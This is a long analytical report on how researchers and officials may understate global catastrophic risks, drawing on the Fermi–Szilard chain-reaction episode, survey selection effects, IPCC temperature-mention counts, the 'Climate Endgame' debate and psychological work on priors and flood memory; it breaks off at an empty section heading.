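# Underreporting of Catastrophic Risks by the People Who Study Them

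## What underreporting a catastrophic risk means

Researchers in several fields, along with some government officials, study events that could kill people worldwide: nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change, and accidents or attacks involving new technologies such as artificial intelligence. Everyone else depends on them to learn how likely such events are. They underreport a risk when they publicly understate or omit a danger that the evidence supports. This can happen without ignorance, because a person can work out in some detail how a catastrophe would happen and still discount it.

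The physicist Enrico Fermi did something like this in early 1939. He had seen that splitting uranium atoms might release neutrons that would split more atoms, starting a chain reaction. By one account he had roughly calculated the hole that a kilogram of exploding uranium would leave in Manhattan. Leo Szilard, another physicist, recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he asked Fermi, through their colleague Isidor Rabi, to keep such ideas secret because they might lead to bombs. Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", which he put at 10% when Rabi asked what he meant. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if one may die of it. According to Szilard, he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing.

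The problem was Fermi's word "remote", because a listener who had not pressed for a figure would probably have guessed one far below 10%. Nothing in the story shows that the 10% estimate itself was wrong. Szilard and Walter Zinn did find the neutrons that March, but faulting Fermi for that would be outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what people knew at the time.

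### Terms

"Underreporting bias" has no agreed technical definition in the study of catastrophes. The nearest established idea is probably the "social attenuation of risk". In *The Social Amplification and Attenuation of Risk*, Kasperson and Kasperson (1996) argue that a risk's effects on society depend heavily on how institutions handle it. Their idea covers society as a whole, while this report is concerned with the people who produce and communicate risk estimates. Underreporting here means that what researchers and officials study, believe, say or publish systematically omits or understates a risk that the available evidence supports. This can happen without bad motives, and it does not include scattered errors in both directions.

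A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or damage on a worldwide scale, up to and including human extinction. This is close to common usage. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) write of death and destruction on a global scale, and Title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Domestic Security*, refers to events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

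Scholars disagree more about existential risk. The American statute limits the term to human extinction. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, at the latest in the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe would have to be early extinction. Many writers also include outcomes that people survive but that permanently destroy humanity's long-term prospects, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation. Cremer and Kemp object that defining the term by lost value ties the field to one group's idea of what is valuable. The objection has some merit, but most of the estimates in dispute use the wider sense, so existential risk here means a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term prospects.

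A probability estimate is the number someone gives for the chance of an event, ideally within a stated period. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence. A private estimate is the probability a person actually believes, rather than the one they state in public.

Not everybody may have a private estimate. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, quotes a survey in which 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the surveyors gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before asking them to fill in "1 in X". The median became 1 in 15 million. People whose answers change that much with the format of the question may have no settled belief to conceal. Specialists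 presumably have steadier views, though titotal also shows that AI experts' answers to a single question about extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

### Five places where a risk can drop out

A risk passes through several hands on its way from research question to public decision, and it can go missing at each of these stages:

1. Nobody examines it, or far fewer people do than its likelihood and severity would warrant.
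2. Researchers examine it and believe it too unlikely to matter, although the evidence supports a higher figure.
3. A researcher believes the risk is substantial and keeps quiet, or states a lower number.
4. A panel writes a joint report and settles on milder wording than many of its members would use alone.
5. The report describes the risk fairly and nobody acts on it.

The last of these is not strictly underreporting, since somebody did report the risk. It belongs on the list because the public is no safer than if nobody had reported it.

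*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes interviews in which David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people. At first the specialists disputed that this could ever happen. After Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason why it could not, and had them think through what properties such a disease would need, only one still called it impossible, and the group reached a reasonable degree of consensus. They remained unwilling to let him quote them, because they thought even discussing such events could harm their reputations. Manheim had not published the work when the paper described it, and it cannot show how common the pattern is, though *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found a similar reluctance to warn across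 ten studies.

The stages are hard to separate in practice. Szilard recalled that in 1939 Fermi went to Washington and told a Navy committee about uranium "in his cautious way", and that nothing came of it. Fermi may have undersold the danger, or the committee might have ignored a blunter speaker too.

A survey can understate how worried researchers are even when every answer is honest, because the most worried may not answer. Suppose five researchers privately put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 30%. The median, or middle value, is 2% and the mean is 8.6%. If the two most worried researchers stay silent, the median falls to 1% and the mean to about 1%.

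| What the five researchers do | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All state their private estimates | 2% | 8.6% |
| Those at 10% and 30% stay silent | 1% | 1.0% |
| Those at 10% and 30% both say 2% | 2% | 1.4% |
| Those at 0.1% and 1% stay silent | 10% | 14% |

The median stays the same when worried people lower their answers to the middle of the group, but it falls when they don't answer. The last row matters just as much. If people who think a risk is negligible skip surveys about it, the same selection effect (a distortion that arises because the people observed are not typical of the whole) makes the published figure too high.

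### Error, secrecy and justified doubt

A low published number can have other causes. The commonest is presumably honest error, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why it matters so much for very small probabilities. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, and the probability a reader should actually use is

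P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

If an argument that looks very solid has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and the catastrophe would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance even with that flaw, the second term is one in a million. That is far larger than the first term and makes the total about a thousand times the report's own figure. One in a thousand may understate the chance of a serious flaw, since Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model by which between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones.

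Argument failure occurs when the model or reasoning behind an estimate is wrong. The possibility of it makes little difference to a moderate estimate such as 10%, but almost any allowance for it raises a minuscule one. A hidden flaw in one report is therefore an honest error, but a field that habitually published one-in-a-billion estimates without this allowance would be underreporting, even if its members were honest.

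Secrecy is also different from underreporting. Szilard wanted to keep the neutron results out of the journals because he took the danger seriously and did not want German physicists to see them. In the same months he wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot, asked the US Navy for money and drafted the letter that Albert Einstein signed for President Roosevelt. If the results had stayed secret, the public would have learned nothing, but the officials who could act were hearing more from Szilard than from anyone else.

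A low estimate is sometimes correct. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and, trying to be humble, puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so anyone who rejects the 5% figure is correcting a mistake. titotal later extended this criticism to the field's most prominent estimates in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026).

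To distinguish justified doubt from underreporting, we need some independent idea of what the evidence supports, and often we have none. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that laboratory work on modified influenza viruses starts a pandemic. Both came from the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of an infection in the laboratory by the chance that biosecurity then fails, yet they differ by a factor of more than ten million. At least one must be badly wrong, but the size of the gap doesn't show which.

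### How researchers arrive at a number

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. The most direct way to estimate a risk is to count past events and divide by the time elapsed, which works tolerably for asteroids and volcanic eruptions. For events without precedent, researchers can extrapolate from smaller ones, but this quickly becomes unreliable. The death tolls of over 13,000 recorded terrorist attacks follow a regular statistical curve, which titotal extends to the whole human population. This gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction within 50 years. If the curve bent downwards only very slightly, the estimate would be a thousandth of that or less.

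Models break the catastrophe into steps or causes. Martin Hellman, for instance, estimated the risk that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 leads to nuclear war by multiplying the probabilities of four events in sequence. Beard and colleagues note that he openly chose his evidence so as not to seem "alarmist", so readers know that this choice lowers his estimate. Other researchers adapt large existing models, such as those of the climate.

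The remaining method is to ask people. In the review, 45% of sources relied at least partly on subjective opinion, with no direct reference to data or a model. These included every source on AI. Some structured procedures improve on a bare guess. In the Delphi technique, for example, experts answer in rounds and see an anonymised summary of one another's reasons between rounds.

These methods rest on two ideas of probability. On the frequentist view, a probability is a long-run rate in repeated observations. On the Bayesian view, it is a degree of belief, which starts from a prior and changes with evidence by a fixed rule. There is so little evidence about extinction that a Bayesian estimate depends heavily on the prior. Underreporting could therefore be harder to detect in a stated belief than in an observed rate. Anyone can recount the craters, but if an expert believes 10% and says 2%,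 an outsider has no calculation to redo.

### Why a quiet century settles little

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is a nearly useless check on a 1% estimate, because someone who gives it a 1% chance this century is 99% confident that it will not happen. If a person thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, then after a century without the catastrophe, their confidence in the 1% figure falls from 50% to 49.75% under Bayes' rule.

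Past records have the same weakness. Beard and colleagues imagine an asteroid of a certain size that strikes with a probability of 0.004 a year, or once in 250 years on average. There is about a 67% chance that 100 years of data would include no strike, and anyone who then estimated the risk from strikes alone would put it at zero. Data on near misses can help. The problem is worse for human extinction, because nobody would be alive afterward to record it.

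Long track records would be more informative. In *How much should the ideal person*, worldspiritsockpuppet suggests scoring many predictions from a person or movement together. But the number of predictions required is large. If a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance to each of a series of unrelated disasters, it takes about 300 such warnings before the chance that none comes true drops below 5%.

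### Indirect tests

The remaining evidence is indirect. One test compares how much research an outcome receives with how likely it is. In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) counted how often each temperature appears in reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. At a carbon dioxide concentration of 700 parts per million, warming of 3 °C or more has a probability of about two-thirds, but it received just over 10% of the mentions. This result depends a good deal on the concentration chosen. At 550 parts per million, and excluding a special report on 1.5 °C that governments had requested, coverage and probability overlap. Jehn and colleagues also acknowledge that mentions are a rough proxy for research. The test can suggest that a topic is neglected, but not why.

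A second test compares what experts say publicly with what they say anonymously. In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed the 233 living scientists who had written an IPCC report, and 92 replied. Six in ten expected at least 3 °C of warming by 2100, according to Scientific American's *Top Climate Scientists Are Skeptical That Nations Will Rein in Global Warming*. The panel's reports mainly describe what would follow from different levels of emissions, while the respondents were also guessing what governments will do, so their answers don't necessarily show a gap between private belief and official report. A later survey of 211 IPCC authors, *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (2024), likewise found most of them sceptical that the world will stay well below 2 °C. It also found that authors with extreme views think they are closer to the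 average than they are, which if anything counts against the idea that worried experts keep quiet because they know they are alone. A cleaner comparison would ask the same people the same question twice, once anonymously and once under their own names.

The third test compares old forecasts with outcomes, using nearer events as a stand-in for catastrophes. In 2022 a tournament gathered predictions from 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. Participants underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Participants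 overestimated green technology, expecting machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually removed. Both errors arguably made the future look safer than it was, but neither concerned a catastrophe. The forecasters who were most accurate on these questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk than the least accurate. The next large batch of questions will not have answers until 2030.

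## Which catastrophes researchers study and which they leave out

Before anyone can estimate how likely a catastrophe is, someone has to decide to study it. Researchers choose their questions for reasons such as curiosity, funding and government requests, and a hazard's likelihood and severity may have little to do with the choice. Climate research is a good field to search for gaps because it is very large and the IPCC summarizes it every six or seven years in reports that anyone can search.

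### Temperatures in the IPCC's reports

Jehn and colleagues counted every temperature of the form "X °C" in six IPCC reports from 2013 to 2019: the three volumes of the fifth assessment (on physical science, impacts and ways to cut emissions) and special reports on 1.5 °C of warming, on land, and on the ocean and ice. The probabilities came from *Climate Shock*, a 2015 book in which the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman estimated how likely each amount of warming is at a given concentration of carbon dioxide. Jehn and colleagues focused on 700 parts per million, which many standard scenarios pass by 2100, and 550, roughly the level the world would reach if governments carried out the policies and plans they had stated by 2020.

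More than half of the mentions were of 1.5 °C, and 2 °C also appeared much more often than its probability would justify. At 700 parts per million, the most likely outcome is 3 °C, which received less than 3% of mentions. Warming of 6 °C or more, which has a 10% chance at that concentration, received less than 1%. Even these shares overstate the attention given to high warming, because many of the high figures don't refer to average global warming. The fifth assessment's volume on impacts mentions "8 °C" three times, but one mention refers to local warming in the Arctic and another to the temperature at which salmon do best.

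*Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2022) extended the count to all IPCC reports up to April 2022, which contain about 11,000 temperature mentions. The first four assessments gave roughly equal space to temperatures above and below 2 °C. The focus shifted to lower temperatures in the fifth and further in the sixth, where only 14% of mentions are above 2 °C and 49% are of 1.5 °C alone. Without the special report on 1.5 °C, that 49% is still 45%. The team also checked 60 random mentions of each temperature by hand. Up to 4 °C, about 70–90% referred to a change in the global average, but above 4 °C only 10–40% did, so the true share for high temperatures is even lower.

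The team then looked for innocent explanations. Scientists had narrowed their estimates of climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, but they had ruled out low values as well as high ones. IPCC authors might also have started writing more about the middle of the century, when temperatures will be lower than in 2100. The team tested this by counting the years mentioned in the reports, and found a similar spread in the last three assessments. They concluded that the likely cause was the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which governments promised to hold warming well below 2 °C and to try for 1.5 °C. The dates fit this explanation. Although the fifth assessment came out before Paris, governments had already adopted the 2 °C goal at Cancún in 2010, and that figure became prominent in the assessment.

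### What the count can and cannot measure

If policy targets explain the shift, though, the count may not measure research at all. A sentence about what it would take to stay below 1.5 °C adds to the count even if nobody has studied a world that is 1.5 °C warmer. In the online discussion of Jehn and colleagues' follow-up, one reader suggested checking how many of the low figures appear near phrases such as "Paris Agreement" or "well below", and Jehn thought this was a good idea. The check would take little work, and the 14% figure is hard to interpret without it.

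A more damaging objection is that climate researchers usually start from a standard scenario of future emissions, which they run through their models, rather than from a temperature. The most extreme scenario, RCP8.5 (SSP5-8.5 in its newer version), leads to a little over 4 °C of warming by 2100, so a paper on wheat yields under RCP8.5 is research into a 4 °C world even if it never mentions "4 °C". Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, report that the two versions make up about half of all scenario mentions in the impacts volumes of the last two assessments. Pielke (2022), in *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, reports that a simple Google Scholar search found about 20 studies a day using them.

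In reply to a similar criticism, Jehn said that mentions of RCP8.5, the most extreme scenario, had grown by only about 10% between the fifth and sixth assessments, far less than mentions of temperature had changed. This seems to concede the main point, because if researchers rely on that scenario about as much as before, fewer mentions of high temperatures need not mean less research on them. The 2021 claim that researchers "severely neglected" warming of 3 °C and above therefore looks too strong, at least for direct effects such as crop losses and floods.

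Jehn and colleagues have better answers to the complaint that counting mentions is a crude measure. They found a similar distribution when they searched two databases of academic papers, although the searches returned many false hits. The IPCC's authors had also said in the fifth assessment that quantitative estimates of total impacts above 3 °C were rare.

The probabilities are also open to question because the Wagner and Weitzman curve predates the Paris Agreement. Jehn and colleagues accept that other estimates would give different numbers, but argue that the mismatch is too large to disappear and persists at 600 parts per million. Official projections have fallen since then. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected 2.8 °C of warming this century under current policies, down from 3.1 °C a year earlier. The agency's figure was 2.6 °C in September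 2026, according to Argus Media's *World to exceed 1.5°C rise in ‘next few years’: UN* (2026), and 2.8 °C again in October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

Warming of 3 °C is no longer the central expectation, and the 10% chance of 6 °C applies to a greenhouse gas concentration well above the one that Jehn and colleagues linked to stated policies. But the newer projections of 2.6–2.8 °C are still well above 2 °C, and the follow-up cites a range of 2.1 to 3.9 °C for 2100. The newer projections mostly shift the gap to lower temperatures. Jehn has said that he sees it mainly between 2 and 3.5 °C, which is easier to defend than the original emphasis on 3 °C and above. The reports focus most on 1.5 °C, which the world is about to pass. UNEP now calls a temporary breach of that level inevitable, according to Carbon Brief's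 *UNEP* (2026).

### "Climate Endgame" and the replies to it

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue more broadly in *Climate Endgame* that researchers have neglected how warming could bring down whole societies, for example if harvests fail in several regions, food prices jump, governments ban exports and a conflict follows. The early steps in such a sequence are fairly well studied. In the four largest maize-producing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C. Researchers have studied the later steps much less. Kemp and colleagues cite a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, of which only 189 (9%) had a dedicated discussion of more extreme effects or of systemic risks such as famine, migration and conflict. They also point out that none of the 14 special reports the IPCC had published was on catastrophic climate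 change. Their case includes Jehn's counts too, but Luke Kemp is an author of both counts, so this is not independent support.

Kristie Ebi, one of the co-authors, compared the problem to planning before COVID-19. She told the Associated Press that health specialists had discussed how a disease would spread, but not lockdowns, broken supply chains or collapsing economies.

Kemp and colleagues offer three reasons for the neglect. International targets draw attention to 1.5 and 2 °C; climate scientists tend to avoid drama, a habit that the IPCC's consensus procedures may strengthen; and chains of interacting risks are harder to assess. Tim Lenton, another co-author, told Borenstein (2022), in *Chances of climate catastrophe are ignored, scientists say*, that attacks by people who reject climate science had also pushed researchers towards the most likely outcomes and towards low warming. Peñuelas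 and Nogué (2023), in *Catastrophic climate change and the collapse of human societies*, repeat the original three reasons and cite Kemp and colleagues. Only the explanation about targets has much quantitative support, which comes from the timing of the shift in the IPCC's reports. The difficulty of the work is also a plausible cause, and it would explain why direct effects have been studied so much more than their consequences for society.

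Other climate scientists mostly agreed that the subject deserved more work. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to perspective piece commenting on exploring catastrophic climate change scenarios* (2022), Nigel Arnell called the paper broadly right, but thought there were more studies of high emissions than it recognised, and that these tended to cover direct impacts rather than cascading risks. His view is probably the fairest summary of the dispute, since it is consistent with both Pielke's 20 studies a day and the 9% of health papers.

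Burgess and colleagues agreed that scientists should study catastrophic scenarios, but argued that more emphasis on implausible ones would crowd out work on more likely futures. The highest emissions they consider plausible would bring 2.1–3.5 °C of warming by 2100, with projected economic losses of roughly 2–15% of world output. Even on pessimistic assumptions about growth, income per person would more than double in most countries. They also warned that fear of catastrophe can lead to terrible policies, as when alarm about overpopulation contributed to forced sterilisations and abortions.

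The response, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, is that a high-emissions scenario and a catastrophe are different things. A study can assume huge emissions without examining social collapse, and a fragile society could collapse after moderate warming. They list five layers in which disaster could occur: emissions, the response of the Earth system, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the way people react. If each layer independently has a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophic outcome, the chance of catastrophe somewhere in the chain is

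1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

The distinction between emissions and catastrophe is good, but the calculation adds little to it. Nobody has measured the 99% figure, and using 99.9% instead lowers the result to about 0.5%. The calculation also assumes that trouble in any one layer is enough to cause a catastrophe, but very high emissions, for example, do harm only through the later layers.

Much of the remaining criticism concerned communication. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, accepted that scientists need the research but feared that it could make people feel hopeless and stop acting. According to *Climate Endgame*, a post on the University of Hamburg's climate blog, Climate Matters, the research proposals were fairly uncontroversial, but the paper's martial language and claims about plausibility diverted attention to older quarrels. Kemp himself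 told Borenstein that anything close to extinction in the next century was "highly unlikely". Lenton added that research might rule out some of the bad scenarios, in which case "we should all cheer up a bit".

### Short steps from accepted work

The philosopher Adrian Currie offers a more general explanation for such gaps. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, he describes researchers as searching a space of possible answers. In a "cold" search they methodically examine the area close to what they already accept, and in a "hot" search they jump to distant parts. Most people asked to continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 say 9 and look no further, which is a cold search. Currie calls a scientific community creative to the extent that its members, together, are likely to explore a wide area. They do not all need to be adventurous, because cautious people can do this too if they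 start from very different places.

Currie argues that modern science rewards cold searches. Scientists need their peers' approval to get jobs, publish and win grants, and peers tend to judge a proposal by how well it fits work they already respect. Applicants for funding usually have to state their goals and likely results in advance, which is difficult for open-ended research. The head of a large laboratory who takes on risky research puts junior colleagues' careers at risk as well as their own. Those colleagues can't safely take such risks either, because only three or four in every hundred British PhD students will get a permanent university post, according to a *Nature* editorial Currie cites. Work that crosses disciplines often ends up in less prestigious journals, so it can hurt a career even when it is good.

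Taking short steps from accepted questions matters little if the answer lies near existing work, but for an unprecedented catastrophe it may lie further away. There are no past cases from which to build a model, the systems involved interact too much to study separately, and no one has a complete list of the possible catastrophes. Researchers who work this way could miss some of these dangers for a long time.

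Currie calls his argument informal and admits there are exceptions, so it needs checking against cases. It doesn't explain the IPCC's shift in focus to low temperatures well. Peer review and competitive grants were already well established when the IPCC wrote its first four assessments, which covered high and low temperatures about equally. The political targets can better explain the later shift, because pressures that stayed constant can't explain it by themselves.

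Currie's account does better at explaining what climate researchers leave out. RCP8.5 is a ready-made input, so a scientist who has run a crop model with one scenario can study drastic warming by running it again with the extreme one, which is a small research step. Tracing a failed harvest through prices, export bans and war takes several disciplines and has no standard method. Currie's account would predict many studies that rerun models with extreme warming and few that trace the social consequences, as Arnell found. But the difficulty of the work would predict the same pattern, and nobody seems to have separated the two causes.

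### Fifteen interviews

*Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (Nathan and Hyams, 2022) reports interviews of 30 to 80 minutes with fifteen researchers and technologists, about half in AI and half in biotechnology. More than a third were at the top of their field, and four-fifths worked in the United States. The questions were about how to govern catastrophic risks, so the answers are only indirect evidence of how scientists choose their topics.

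Nathan and Hyams sorted the answers into four themes. They call the most striking one the "engineering mindset", a strong pull towards understanding and building things that crowds out interest in the consequences. A senior AI researcher said he would rather not think about policy because he found it "boring" and "distressing". Under "self-government", interviewees generally assumed that experts would have to help regulate their own fields, since few others understand them, though one warned of putting foxes in charge of the chicken coop. Under "pure incentives", interviewees explained their colleagues' behaviour mainly by money and careers, and most had little criticism of academic incentives. "Norms and persuasion" covered fashion, moral conviction and the effect of disasters on opinion.

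The interviews offer mixed evidence for Currie's argument. One interviewee wanted more research into predicting what a stretch of DNA does from its sequence alone, which would help companies screen orders for dangerous material. He said that funders preferred "sexier" projects, that the work could be very boring, and that old unsolved problems put people off because there is usually a literature arguing that they can't be solved. The last reason supports Currie, but the first partly contradicts him, since these funders apparently wanted novelty and passed over useful but dull work. The interviewees' general satisfaction with academic incentives is also weak evidence against him, because they were talking mostly about whether scientists obey research rules and many had done very well under the system.

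Several interviewees described themselves as exceptions among colleagues who didn't care about governance. Nathan and Hyams suggest that scientists may care more than they admit to one another, or that the people who agreed to an interview may have been unusual. The interviews don't show which explanation is right. The authors recruited people through their own contacts, those contacts' suggestions and an effort to fill gaps, and they don't present the sample as representative. Even a random sample of fifteen would have about a 21% chance of including nobody with a view that one scientist in ten holds. Interviews like these can show that an attitude exists and how people justify it, but not how common it is. These interviews also took place before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so one AI researcher's remark that only a "small minority" of the field took misaligned AI seriously may well be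 out of date.

### Which hazards get attention now

In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) give the best overview of the specialist literature. In July 2024, they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. They grouped these by how many references they shared and removed groups on unrelated subjects, such as the threat an illness poses to a patient, which left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

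AI has the most documents, with climate change a close second. Pandemics and emerging biotechnologies each have a cluster. So does global resilience and food security, a topic that began only in 2015 and depends on a small group of authors. The other five clusters cover the field's foundational texts, governance, risk management, reasoning about risk, and transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Whether AI deserves first place depends on probabilities that experts dispute, so the ranking alone is not enough to conclude that researchers have their priorities wrong.

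Annual output grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. It dipped in 2020, when papers on pandemics increased and every other cluster shrank or stood still, presumably because researchers turned to COVID-19. A field this small can change direction quickly after a disaster, but its other subjects then get less attention. Pielke's 20 studies a day would be about 7,300 a year on extreme emissions scenarios alone, nearly fifty times the 2023 output of the entire catastrophic-risk literature. The two searches used different methods, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

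The growth suggests that scientists can move well beyond established research when someone funds it, which limits Currie's argument. But many of the most prolific authors work at a few dedicated institutes, and one of these, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has closed. About 60% of publications come from the United States and Britain, and no single journal serves the whole field. This is roughly what Currie would expect of a subject that ordinary departments don't reward.

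Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, although scholars have studied it for about as long as they have studied human-caused climate change. The search terms may be part of the reason. "Global catastrophic risk" became a common phrase only after 2008, and a specialist on deterrence or on the climatic effects of nuclear war can spend a career without using it. The missing cluster is therefore weak evidence that too few people study nuclear war, though the United Nations did let more than thirty years pass between its studies of what such a war would do.

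## How low prior beliefs hold estimates down

Researchers who examine a hazard already have some idea of how likely it is, and this prior affects how much new evidence changes their estimate. Suppose a finding is 20 times more likely if a danger is real than if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, anyone who learns of it should multiply their odds by 20. A person who starts at 1 in 10,000 has odds of 1 to 9,999, which become 20 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.2%. A person who starts at 1% has odds of 1 to 99, which become 20 to 99, or about 17%. Both have handled the evidence correctly, but the second might now call for precautions, while the first would probably still call the danger remote.

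The gap closes if more findings of the same strength arrive, each independent of the others:

| Prior | After one finding | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 80% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 3.8% | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 0.04% | 0.8% |

For an unprecedented catastrophe, there may never be a second or third finding. A low prior is correct for most imaginable disasters, but it leads to underreporting when it is lower than a person's existing knowledge justifies.

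### Tests that seem not worth running

A prior also affects whether anyone looks for evidence. Officials might pay for protection against a danger only if they put its probability above 5%. Suppose they could run a test that gives a positive result 80% of the time if the danger is real and 4% of the time if it isn't. Officials who start at 1% would move to 17% after a positive result, so the test could change their decision. Officials who start at 1 in 10,000 would move only to 0.2%. Neither result would change what they do, so the test seems a waste of money. Three positive results would take them to 44%, but they never run the first test. Their estimate stays at 1 in 10,000, and an outsider could easily mistake it for the result of an investigation.

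The officials' 5% threshold is part of the problem. If the catastrophe would cost 10,000 times as much as reliable protection, the protection is worth buying at any probability above 1 in 10,000, so a probability of 0.2% is more than enough. The test may also be much cheaper than the protection. The astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994) argued that better estimates of the danger from asteroids were well worth having because they cost little compared with many other things people pay for.

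In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) treats Fermi's "Nuts!" as a case of someone finding a possibility too remote to investigate. The example fits only partly, because Fermi put the chance at 10%, which is high enough to justify an experiment. It also suggests that the loop can break when someone else takes the possibility more seriously, as Szilard did. The neutrons that he and Zinn found were evidence for everyone, including Fermi. A low prior is therefore most likely to block inquiry when everyone able to run the test shares it.

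### Judging by what comes to mind

People can base a prior about house fires on records, and Yudkowsky reviews several decades of psychological experiments on what they use instead for events without precedent. One candidate is the availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most people wrongly guess that more English words have R as their first letter than as their third, because words that begin with R are easier to think of. Nobody can recall a human extinction, so Yudkowsky suggests that people may underestimate its probability.

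The results are less clear-cut in the main experiment he cites on judging risks, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). The researchers made 106 pairs from 41 causes of death. They asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, which cause in each pair killed more people in the United States, and how many times more. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students chose strokes, and the students' average answer was that accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. The students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which in fact killed 20 times as many.

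Across the experiments, people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. The experiments can't show whether people also overestimate unprecedented hazards, because the researchers excluded obscure and unfamiliar causes.

Psychologists have often blamed the news for these errors, since newspapers report many more murders than suicides even though suicide is more common. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, tested this explanation by reanalysing the original data with two later studies from Germany and Switzerland. News coverage exaggerated dramatic causes of death in all three studies. People's estimates exaggerated them only in the original study, and the combined data favoured no such bias in people's estimates. Further analysis suggested that people rely more on deaths among those they know than on the media. If so, people might give little weight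 to a catastrophe that has never killed anyone's friends or relatives, however often it appears in the news, though participants in these studies did not judge any such catastrophe.

### The largest flood anyone remembers

Research on floods is better evidence of underestimation. For a 1962 dissertation, the geographer Robert Kates interviewed owners of homes and businesses on the flood plain in LaFollette, Tennessee, which had flooded badly in 1950, and compared the town with five others. Yudkowsky quotes his conclusion that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses people thought they should worry about. They expected more floods but had trouble imagining one much larger than the last.

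Their precautions also faded. In *Appreciation for a 1962 dissertation and its author Robert W. Kates (1929-2018)*, William Travis highlights several business owners who told Kates that they had stocked up on sandbags right after the flood, later got rid of the sand but kept the bags, and by the time of the interviews weren't sure where the bags were.

Experience did help where floods came repeatedly. People there had worked out elaborate ways to cope, such as using sump pumps and moving their goods upstairs. But successful flood protection can remove that experience. Yudkowsky cites later work by Burton and colleagues, who reported that dams and levees prevent the regular small floods, so people take fewer precautions. When a large flood comes, it then causes so much more damage that the average yearly loss rises. Kates had already noticed that large spending on flood control had not reduced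 average damage, but he thought better records and a temporary increase in flooding explained part of this.

The engineers also had trouble estimating floods. According to Travis, one calculation for LaFollette's creek made the once-in-1,000-years flood one and a half times as large as another source's "maximum probable" flood. Kates complained that experts often presented guesses as facts.

Catastrophe researchers could make the residents' mistake on a larger scale. The influenza of 1918 killed 25 to 50 million people and the Second World War about 60 million, and Yudkowsky thinks that people reason differently, and worse, about much larger death tolls. The infectious-disease specialists whom David Manheim interviewed at first denied that a natural disease could ever kill a billion people, as one would expect if they treated the worst remembered epidemic as the limit. The comparison is loose,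 though, because the residents in the flood studies had no training in probability.

### Harsher scrutiny of unwelcome evidence

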